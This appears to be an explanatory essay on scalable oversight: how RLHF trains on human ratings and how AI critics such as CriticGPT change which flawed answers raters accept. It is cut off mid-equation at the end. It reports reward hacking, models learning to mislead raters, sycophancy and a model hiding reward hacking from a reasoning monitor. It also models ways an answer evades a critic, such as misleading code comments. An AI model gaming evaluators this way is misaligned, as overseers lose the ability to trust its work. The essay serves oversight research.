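# AI-Assisted Raters: What a Model Must Convince When Human Evaluators Work with an AI Critic

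## How human ratings train a model and where a critic enters

Developers train chat models partly on human judgements. People read a model's answers and say which they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. These people are called raters (or labellers, contractors or annotators), and the model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. This method depends on raters being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is hard when the answer is a long program or a factual essay. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore tried giving raters help from a second AI model, such as a critic, which reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. Raters with this help accept different answers, so training produces a different policy.

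### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and trained agents on those comparisons while collecting feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded like this:

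1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tune the language model to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts). The result is the starting policy.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a larger set of prompts (about 33,000), and contractors rank them.
3. The developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
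4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers get high numbers from the reward model. This step uses another 31,000 prompts, and no human rates the answers to them.

Steps 2 to 4 can repeat with fresh answers from the improved policy.

The usual mathematics is short. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number that the reward model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The standard assumption is that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

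$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

and training picks the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most likely. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

Neither formula has a term for whether $y$ is correct, so correctness affects training only through the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves.

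### What the reward pays for

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file lies inside the directory `/safedir`. The task comes from McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, and a flawed answer to it might look like this:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
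        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

A rater finds that the function opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`. A more suspicious rater tries `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, which it also refuses, so the function looks right. But it opens `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, because that path also begins with the characters `/safedir`, and it follows symbolic links from inside the directory to anywhere on the disk.

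A correct answer resolves links and compares whole path components. It passes the same tests as the flawed one but is a little longer and harder to read. If raters are indifferent between the two, the reward model scores them equally and training does nothing to remove the flaw. If raters slightly prefer the tidier, flawed version, training can make it much more common. The optimum of the objective above multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. In an invented but plausible case, the starting policy writes the flawed version 20% of the time, raters prefer it in 60% of comparisons, and $\beta = 0.1$. The odds of the flawed version then grow by a factor of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, and the policy ends up writing it about 94% of the time.

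For training purposes, persuasion is any property of a text that makes an evaluator accept it for reasons other than its being right. It doesn't require an intent to deceive. Some wrong answers happen to look right, raters accept those more often than other wrong answers, and optimisation makes them common. OpenAI's post on the 2017 work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes an early case that involved no language. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Gaining reward through errors in the evaluation, without doing the task better, is called reward hacking.

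*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states the same argument as a theorem for one kind of persuasion, agreement with the user's false premises. RLHF increases such agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting policy's high-reward answers. Collecting more ratings does not fix this if raters err in the same direction, and there is some evidence that they do, at least on questions of value. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets was systematic and biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

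### The 2024 study and the dispute about it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on real people. It distinguishes three rewards that are easily confused: whether the answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time judges it correct, and the score from an automatic stand-in for the rater. Training optimizes the stand-in's score, and the researchers worried that this would also raise human ratings without making the answers more correct.

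The study used two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. For the story questions, the researchers trained the model against two different reward models, one built from human judgements of this task and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the second task. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests for its problem. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one human's verdicts and another's.

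Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per story question and ten per program, and could write and run their own tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The raters' verdicts changed a good deal:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
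|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training. On a question with two options, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, although the initial 42.9% was already close to chance.

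The raters' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves; afterwards they were consistent and cited invented quotations or statistics. The wrong programs became denser and used fewer helper functions, so raters relied on tests, which the programs passed. In one case the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, against 58.3% for the earlier model's, yet it passed every test the rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained a model on true correctness. That model did get more answers right, and it misled raters far less often when it was wrong.

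How far this applies to ordinary training is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training runs cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. Using GPT-4o as the reader, they estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story. The policy therefore usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, the reward model could not check its answers against the story, and training could improve only how the arguments sounded. In their rerun, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

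They then fixed one of the three set-ups, the one with the Chatbot Arena reward model, by giving both models the full story, switching to a newer base model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not rerun the human study or retrain on the programming task. They found that about a third of the programming problem statements were cut off at the end, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

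The original team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that common training libraries also truncate inputs, and that they withheld the story on purpose because a rater in a hurry can't check a long text either. They call the experiment a "model organism", meaning a deliberately built example of a problem. The 2024 paper presented the experiment as showing what standard practice produces, but that claim is hard to defend for the story questions.

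The human measurements still show that people accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often, but the criticism casts doubt on how often a competent training pipeline would produce such a model. The failed replication is also useful. When both the policy and the evaluator had the text, answering correctly was the easier way to earn a high reward, but that option was unavailable without the text.

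Later work offers evidence of the same incentive but doesn't settle how strong it is. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score above 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading by means of true statements). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GPT-4o responding with admiration to a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues also consider the incentive clear in theory and already visible in deployed systems, though developers optimised those systems on feedback from users, who differ from paid raters.

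### Where the critic enters

One response to errors that evaluators can't see is to give them an assistant that points the errors out. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) argues that people need such assistants because models may learn to give answers that look good but contain errors people systematically miss.

The file function shows why this might work. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, their critic, CriticGPT, comments on the line with the path check that `startswith()` is insecure because of symbolic links and similarly named directories. A rater who would never have thought of `/safedir_private` can now test this in a minute by creating such a directory and calling the function. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, state the general assumption that evaluating the assistance has to be simpler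 than evaluating the original answer, as verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Ordinary human feedback already makes a similar assumption, that judging an answer is easier than writing a good one, and the critic makes the human's task easier still.

Saunders and colleagues back the assumption with an analogy from complexity theory. Treat the human as a computer with a limited time budget and the model as one without limits. If the human must demonstrate answers, training reaches only problems that the human can solve (the class P). If the human judges answers, it reaches problems whose solutions the human can check (NP and its complement, co-NP). With a critic, the question becomes whether there is an answer $y$ such that no critique $c$ of it is one the human would recognise as valid:

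$$\exists y\,\forall c\;\neg V(x,y,c),$$

where $V$ stands for the human's check. This defines a class one level higher, which complexity theorists believe to be strictly larger. The analogy is generous to everyone involved, since it assumes a critic that finds a valid objection whenever there is one and a checker that never makes a mistake.

Outside the analogy, the assumption holds better for some flaws than for others. A critique that gives an input on which a program fails is about the best case. McAleese and colleagues note that raters may struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims. Saunders and colleagues point out that some sound judgements are hard to explain. For example, people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would have trouble explaining why a given cat is not a dog. One good critique can establish that an answer is wrong, but the answer may still be wrong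 when a critique finds nothing serious.

This kind of research is called scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI output that they could not judge well alone. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, raises the concern that models could reach a point where they produce work beyond what people can supervise. The aim is for supervision to grow along with the models. Some at DeepMind now prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest merely getting through more items.

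A critique is only one form that the help can take. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an assistant for raters who check single sentences for factual accuracy, and because its output had separate parts they could choose what each group of raters saw. Between their work and OpenAI's, the main forms are these:

- critiques, usually several comments, each on a quoted part of the answer;
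- evidence, such as search results and verbatim quotations from web pages, with no conclusion drawn;
- a verdict with a confidence score, which in this assistant was the share of up to 50 sampled runs that agreed with the majority, shown with or without the reasoning behind it;
- two opposed arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", in a single-round version of debate.

These kinds of help leave the rater with different jobs. A rater given only evidence still has to form a judgement, whereas one given a verdict with a percentage beside it can simply copy the verdict. Jain and colleagues found that raters shown both tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. Critiques fall in between, since each comment makes a claim but also shows the rater where to look. In OpenAI's 2022 and 2024 experiments, critiques helped people find more flaws.

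When a critic is added, the policy writes an answer, the critic writes a critique of it, and the rater reads both and gives the rating that training will use. The critic can itself be part of the process it is meant to repair. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write answers and to criticise them. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with contractors rating its critiques, so training also selects for critiques that raters accept.

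## What an answer must get past when the rater has a critic

A flawed answer earns a good rating from an unassisted rater if the rater misses the flaw. With a critic, the rating also depends on whether the critic reports the flaw, whether the rater believes the report, and how hard the rater looks for problems the critic didn't report. A small probability model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine.

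### The acceptance model

Take one type of flaw, and suppose that a flawed answer contains just one. Four probabilities describe what happens to it:

- $h$ is the chance that an unassisted rater finds the flaw.
- $q$ is the chance that the critic reports it.
- $a$ is the chance that the rater accepts a true report.
- $h_0$ is the chance that the rater finds the flaw when the critic is silent about it.

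An unassisted rater accepts the flawed answer with probability $1-h$. An assisted rater catches the flaw if the critic reports it and the rater agrees (probability $qa$), or if the critic leaves it out and the rater finds it anyway (probability $(1-q)h_0$). The chance that an assisted rater accepts the answer is therefore

$$1-[\,qa+(1-q)h_0\,].$$

This model assumes that a rater who dismisses a true report never finds the flaw another way. Real raters sometimes do find it, for instance by running a test, and to that extent the model understates how much a critic helps. It also leaves out sound answers, which raters may reject because of a critic's false alarms.

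The least obvious term, $h_0$, would equal $h$ if raters searched the rest of the answer exactly as they would alone, but there are reasons to expect it to be higher or lower.

Reliance on the critic pushes $h_0$ below $h$. A rater who trusts the critic may take its silence about a passage as a sign that the passage is fine. In Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a review by GPT-4. Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points on average and looked mostly at the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. Developers' attention narrowed in the same way when the researchers gave them a review that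 listed every planted problem. The study didn't measure $h_0$ directly, but this behaviour would lower it.

Other kinds of AI help have given similar results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked at questions that an AI model had got wrong. Panels of three raters answered 36.7% of them correctly without help and 20.6% with the model's suggestions. A second kind of assistance gave a similar drop. The comparison is observational, and a wrong suggestion probably misleads people more than a critic's silence does. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also treats helping judges as a hard problem when they see output from an AI that is usually, but not always, right.

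If the critic handles routine checks, the rater can use the saved time on whatever the critic is bad at, which would push $h_0$ above $h$. The evidence for this is thin. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft, the contractors often deleted some and occasionally added their own. They were evidently still looking for problems themselves, but that doesn't mean they found more than they would have alone.

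Jain and colleagues note that teams of contractors and CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. In the model, a team catches the same number of flaws as its critic when $q(1-a)=(1-q)h_0$, which means that raters reject as many true reports as they find flaws unprompted.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy makes two kinds of mistake when it writes functions that open files. The first is a prefix bug, as in the earlier example, where `/safedir_private` passes a check for `/safedir`. The second is a subtler timing bug, where the function checks the path properly but another process can replace the file with a link before the function opens it.

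Unassisted raters find either kind 30% of the time ($h=0.3$). The critic reports 60% of prefix bugs but only 5% of timing bugs. Raters accept 80% of true reports ($a=0.8$) and find 10% of the flaws that the critic leaves out ($h_0=0.1$). Assisted raters then accept

$$1-(0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.1)=48\%$$

of the answers with prefix bugs and

$$1-(0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.1)=86.5\%$$

of those with timing bugs. Unassisted raters accept 70% of both.

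If the policy makes prefix bugs and timing bugs equally often, assisted raters accept about 67% of its flawed answers. An experiment on those answers would show that the critic helps slightly. But if training replaces all the prefix bugs with timing bugs, assisted raters accept 86.5% of the flawed answers, which is more than unassisted raters would accept.

This result depends heavily on $h_0$:

| Share of flawed answers accepted | No critic | $h_0=0.1$ | $h_0=0.3$ | $h_0=0.4$ |
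|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix bugs ($q=0.6$) | 70% | 48% | 40% | 36% |
| Timing bugs ($q=0.05$) | 70% | 86.5% | 67.5% | 58% |
| Even mix | 70% | 67% | 54% | 47% |

When raters search as hard as they would alone ($h_0=h=0.3$), the critic's reports can only add to the bugs they find. The critic still catches far more prefix bugs than timing bugs.

So far the shift from one bug to the other has been an assumption. The earlier formula for the optimum of RLHF, which weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, gives a rough idea of how far training would push it. Let the reward $r$ be the share of raters who accept the answer, suppose that they accept every correct answer, and take $\beta=0.1$ as before. A policy that starts with 40% correct answers, 30% prefix bugs and 30% timing bugs ends up as follows:

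| Ratings used for training | Correct | Prefix bugs | Timing bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Critic, $h_0=0.1$ | 83.4% | 0.3% | 16.2% |
| Critic, $h_0=0.3$ | 97.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

Training improves the policy in all three cases, since correct answers still score highest. But when raters rely on the critic, the trained policy makes more than twice as many mistakes as it does with unassisted raters, even though the critic looked helpful before training. When raters keep searching for flaws themselves, the policy makes less than half as many mistakes as it does with unassisted raters. In both cases, most of the remaining mistakes are timing bugs. The critic's uneven coverage therefore determines which flaws survive, and the raters' reliance on it determines whether there are more flaws than without a critic.

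### Three routes of persuasion

The chance that an assisted rater catches a flaw can also be written as $h_0+q(a-h_0)$. The rater is therefore less likely to catch the flaw if $q$ is lower (as long as $a$ exceeds $h_0$), if $a$ is lower, or if $h_0$ is lower. Each corresponds to a different way for the answer to be persuasive.

An answer persuades the critic when something about it other than its being right keeps $q$ low. It may contain a flaw that the critic seldom recognises, such as the timing bug. Or it may contain a flaw that the critic normally would report, presented in a way that keeps the critic quiet. Suppose the policy adds a comment to the flawed path check:

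```python
    # abspath() removes "..", and no other directory has a name
    # starting with "/safedir", so a prefix check is enough here
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
```

The comment is correct about `..`, but its claim about other directories is unsupported, and it does not account for links. A critic that believes the comment will not report the bug. If the comment lowers $q$ for prefix bugs from 0.6 to 0.05, raters accept 86.5% of the same bugs instead of 48%.

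AI code reviewers do make this kind of mistake. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,800 past code changes from ordinary software projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. In some of the failures, the reviewer had relied on a misleading code comment or change description. A policy in training produces many variants of each answer, and if some wording happens to mislead the critic this way, training will reinforce it.

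Persuading the rater through the critic depends on $h_0$. The critic doesn't flag the flaw, and the rater takes this as evidence that the answer is sound. In the example, raters who search as hard as they would alone accept 67.5% of timing bugs, while those who rely on the critic accept 86.5%. The 19-point difference comes from raters relying on the critic not flagging the flaw. The answer doesn't need to be able to fool a careful person working alone, because the rater doesn't examine it that carefully.

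An answer can also lead the rater to dismiss the critic's correct report of a flaw, by making the report look wrong or trivial. This lowers $a$. The code comment above could have this effect, because a rater who reads a warning about similarly named directories, and then sees that the code appears to handle them already, may delete the warning. If $a$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, raters accept 72% of prefix bugs instead of 48%, slightly more than they would without a critic. For timing bugs the rise is only from 86.5% to 88.5%, since there are few true reports to dismiss. Getting reports dismissed therefore matters most for flaws that the critic is good at finding.

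The critic's other comments affect $a$ too. CriticGPT's critique of the file function included a correct point about the path check, along with complaints about opening the file in read-only mode and about printing error messages. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated how serious the other two issues were. A rater who finds those two comments overblown could reasonably discount the correct one as well.

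The three routes call for different remedies. Training the critic on more kinds of flaw raises $q$ but does little for a rater who dismisses true reports. Asking the critic to include a failing input that the rater can run should raise $a$, but it has no effect on flaws the critic never mentions. To raise $h_0$, developers have to change how raters work, for example by having them write down their own findings before they see the critique.

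### The argument that critics move the target

The model supports an argument that a critic changes what counts as persuasive without removing the reward for it. In steps:

1. Training makes answers more common the more readily raters accept them.
2. When raters have a critic, the chance that they accept a flawed answer depends on $q$, $a$ and $h_0$, which vary with the type of flaw and with its presentation.
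3. The policy can produce flawed answers that assisted raters are likely to accept, and on some prompts it produces these more easily than correct ones.
4. Training on assisted ratings therefore makes those flawed answers more common relative to other flawed answers.
5. The reward for being wrong disappears only if the critic and rater together catch nearly every flaw within the policy's reach.

The first step is how RLHF works. There is good evidence for the second, at least for $q$. McAleese and colleagues found that the version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the bugs in its training data. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers missed more bugs in large, mixed changes, and more bugs that required knowledge of code elsewhere in the project. Their best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers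 had caught before the change was merged, but 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The worked example gave both types of bug the same $h$ to keep the arithmetic simple, but in practice $h$ and $q$ may well be low for the same flaws.

The third step is to ask whether a policy can find flaws that are unlikely to be detected. People can find such flaws when they look for them. To produce training data for CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into model-written code and check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the critics and the research team to find. A policy would find such flaws through trial and reward rather than by deliberate search.

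A smaller experiment in the same work used programming contest problems. The researchers sampled from ChatGPT many times to collect pairs of solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from each pair, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected this was because they had used much more computation to find solutions than to criticise them. They had not selected the failing solutions for getting past a critic, so training could make such answers even harder to catch.

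The weakest part of the argument is the claim that flawed answers are sometimes easier to produce than correct ones. This can't be true of every prompt, as Chandna and colleagues' repaired story experiment showed. A critic may itself shift training towards correct answers if it makes wrong ones harder to pass off and the policy can still produce correct ones. The argument is strongest for prompts on which the policy almost never succeeds, because training has few correct answers to reinforce and so mostly reinforces the wrong answers that are hardest to detect.

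The conclusion also covers only the mix of flaws that remain. A policy trained with a critic could have a worse mix but far fewer flaws. McAleese and colleagues worry that their own critics may remove some human biases from the ratings but add new, consistent ones that degrade training. Because of the cost, they didn't test this by training policies with and without critics.

### Can retraining keep up?

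The best reply is that a good critic shrinks the set of flaws that raters accept, and that developers can keep improving it. The model gives this reply some precision. With the numbers of the worked example, a critic lowers the acceptance of a type of flaw whenever

$$q>\frac{h-h_0}{a-h_0}=\frac{0.3-0.1}{0.8-0.1}\approx 0.29.$$

A critic that is far from perfect can still clear this threshold. If retraining raises $q$ for timing bugs from 0.05 to 0.6, the trained policy's share of flawed answers drops from about 17% to under 1%, compared with 7% with unassisted raters. Critics are improving quickly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the share of bugs that the best AI reviewer caught in its first five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so the share it missed fell by nearly half.

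A critic that catches 72% of bugs overall may still catch very few of one kind, and if the policy can easily produce that kind, it can get flawed answers past the critic. The same reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on code from private company repositories, where spotting the bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

The other difficulty is that the policy keeps training too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls this evaluator–policy co-adaptation. When developers find that the policy exploits an evaluator, they repair the evaluator and train the policy against the repaired version. The policy's adaptation may eliminate the exploit or redirect it to whatever the repair did not cover. The survey argues that such loops often end in blind spots common to the evaluator and the policy. In its clearest example, training rewarded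 a model for satisfying a monitor that read its written reasoning, and the model learned to keep its reward hacking out of that reasoning.

The survey also cites Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, for the claim about shared blind spots, but the paper supports that claim less than the citation suggests. The study ran four rounds of RLHF, retraining the reward model each round on new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters, and its scores were treated as the truth. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the true scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth in every set-up. On this evidence, retraining reduces exploitation to a low level and doesn't lead to an endless cycle.

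Retraining worked best when Wolf and colleagues kept the comparisons from every earlier round and restarted the policy from its original state each time. When they instead continued training the latest policy, it often failed to recover if it had already learned to exploit the reward model. If the same holds for critics, a better critic may not undo what a policy learned from a worse one, and developers would need to go back to an earlier version of the policy.

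The models in this study were tiny by current standards, and there were no critics or human raters. More importantly, the simulated rater was correct by definition, so whenever the policy found a new exploit, the next round of comparisons exposed it and the reward model could learn from them. Human raters can miss an exploit even with a critic's help. If neither they nor the critic can see a timing bug, the raters will still rate answers with timing bugs as fine in the next round, and a critic trained on those ratings will learn not to flag such bugs.

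One comparison by McAleese and colleagues suggests that this problem is real. They trained some critics only on unmodified model answers, which had no inserted bugs, so nobody knew in advance what there was to find. Contractors agreed less about which critiques of these answers were better, and the resulting critics did much worse on automated measures. Retraining seems to need flaws that someone has already identified, but the flaws that matter most after a round of training are the ones nobody noticed.

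Wang and colleagues also describe remedies that use the same loop they blame for the problem, such as training the evaluator against the policy's latest exploits. They warn that this needs an anchor outside the loop, citing work in which models that learned only from their own judgements did not become reliable evaluators. For code, the anchor might be a test suite that neither the critic nor the policy has seen, a slow audit by specialists of a small sample of answers, or a set of deliberately inserted bugs, as with CriticGPT. Inserted bugs come with a known answer, but they cover only the kinds of bug that people think to insert, and CriticGPT learned to pass over many of the rest.

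## How much critics help raters find flaws

Most of the direct evidence on how many more flaws raters catch with a critic comes from two OpenAI experiments, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites both and calls critiques a natural way to improve raters' performance. The experiments mainly measured how well people list flaws. For critics to help training, raters must also choose the better answer more often, and the policy must improve as a result. There is less evidence for the first of these effects and even less for the second.

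### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues worked with short summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the useful critique is that the kingdom is in a video game. They fine-tuned a language model on human-written examples to write such summaries, to criticise them, and to judge whether a critique is valid and helpful. They used the model's probability of answering "yes" to that last question as the critique's helpfulness score.

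Raters then received a passage a few pages long, a question and a summary, and listed every flaw they could think of. Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, along with the scores. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and the same person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberately hidden flaw that was hard to spot. Six raters worked on each question, one assisted and one unassisted for each summary, and none of them had seen the passage before.

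Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws. The more detailed results were:

| | Unassisted | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary with a planted flaw | 0.62 | 0.96 |

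Assisted raters copied most of the critiques they submitted from the model. They copied about as many critiques as unassisted raters wrote in total, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own. They edited only 15.3% of the copied critiques. The rest may have needed no editing, or the raters may have accepted them without checking them carefully.

The experiment needed planted flaws because false critiques can affect the measures in the same way as valid ones. If the critic makes a false complaint about a sound summary and the rater clicks to use it, the rater lists one more flaw and gives a lower rating, just as after a real discovery. On those measures, a rater who accepted every suggestion would look like the best rater. Saunders and colleagues had no independent record of what was wrong with most of the summaries, so they could not tell a valid critique of a poor summary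 from a misleading critique of a good one.

The writer of each deliberately flawed summary recorded the hidden flaw and later checked whether the raters had found it. Agreeing with the critic improves this score only if the critic has pointed to a real flaw. The rise in detection from 27% without critiques to 45% with them is therefore the best evidence in the experiment that critiques help raters find flaws. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference is about two and a half standard errors. Assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

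The people who wrote the flawed summaries also judged the validity of every other critique that raters made of them, and the share they judged valid hardly changed with assistance. But assisted raters submitted more critiques, so they must have submitted more invalid ones as well. The figures in the table imply about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without assistance and 0.39 with it. The judges were not neutral, since the critiques were of their own writing.

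The extra flaws were mostly minor, and many were omissions, though raters also found more major and critical problems. Using the critiques took no appreciable extra time. In an earlier version of the experiment, raters found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. The task is quick enough that people can evaluate the summaries well without help, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to tasks that people find hard.

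### Tampering and the training of CriticGPT

Code is harder to check, and McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws there for training as well as for evaluation. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model of the GPT-4 family. They trained it much as OpenAI trains ChatGPT, with one extra step at the start:

1. Contractors take a program that ChatGPT wrote and insert subtle bugs, which the researchers call tampering. For each bug they write an explanation, as if they had just caught it in a code review.
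2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program: three from models and one made up of the contractor's own explanations. The contractor scores each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the inserted bug, whether it misses any severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw, and how good it is overall.
3. The researchers train a reward model on the overall rankings and then train the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

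When the finished critic reviews a program, a search procedure also chooses among 28 candidate critiques, which lets developers trade coverage against false alarms.

Contractors in step 2 can see at once which critiques caught the bug they inserted. Someone comparing critiques of an ordinary program has the same trouble as the raters of the summaries, because they may not know whether an obscure complaint is right or whether a critique that looks thorough has missed the worst bug. Contractors tended to score their own explanations too generously, which introduces a small bias, though they occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful than their own.

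McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on programs with inserted bugs that they had held back from training, and on programs with natural bugs that ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught. Contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers reviewed the same programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors, who didn't know who or what had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in more than 80% of cases on inserted bugs and in 63% on natural bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did.

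Both sets are biased samples of the flaws in ordinary answers. The inserted bugs resemble the critic's training data, which probably inflates its score. A person had already caught each of the natural bugs, which favours the human reviewers. More seriously, the natural set leaves out all the flaws that the original raters missed, which are the ones developers want a critic to find.

A rater's preference for a critique also doesn't show that the critique caught a bug. Contractors working alone made fewer comments, and McAleese and colleagues consider this the main reason they performed worse, ahead of gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. The chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, whoever wrote it. So part of CriticGPT's advantage is that it makes more claims. This is useful in practice, since contractors evidently don't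 list many problems in 50 minutes of paid work.

Training on tampered code helped a good deal. The researchers roughly extrapolated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs. Both critics are now old models, and the AI code reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 improved greatly within a few months, so the detection rates from 2022 and 2024 are a poor guide to what a current critic can find. The behaviour of the people using the critic may have changed less.

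### What the rater adds

Contractors working with CriticGPT started from a form pre-filled with its comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and other contractors preferred them in 60.4% of comparisons with unassisted critiques. But CriticGPT's own critiques were preferred in 62.8% of comparisons with unassisted critiques of natural bugs, and were at least as comprehensive as those of the assisted contractors. The contractors mostly helped by removing some of CriticGPT's false and trivial complaints.

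In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, professional developers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers who started from scratch. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the problems on average. If the developers had searched independently and added what they found to GPT-4's review, together they should have found about 70%.

These numbers allow a crude estimate of $h_0$, the chance that a rater finds a flaw when the critic is silent about it. If developers kept every correct report, then

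$$0.42+0.58\,h_0=0.50,$$

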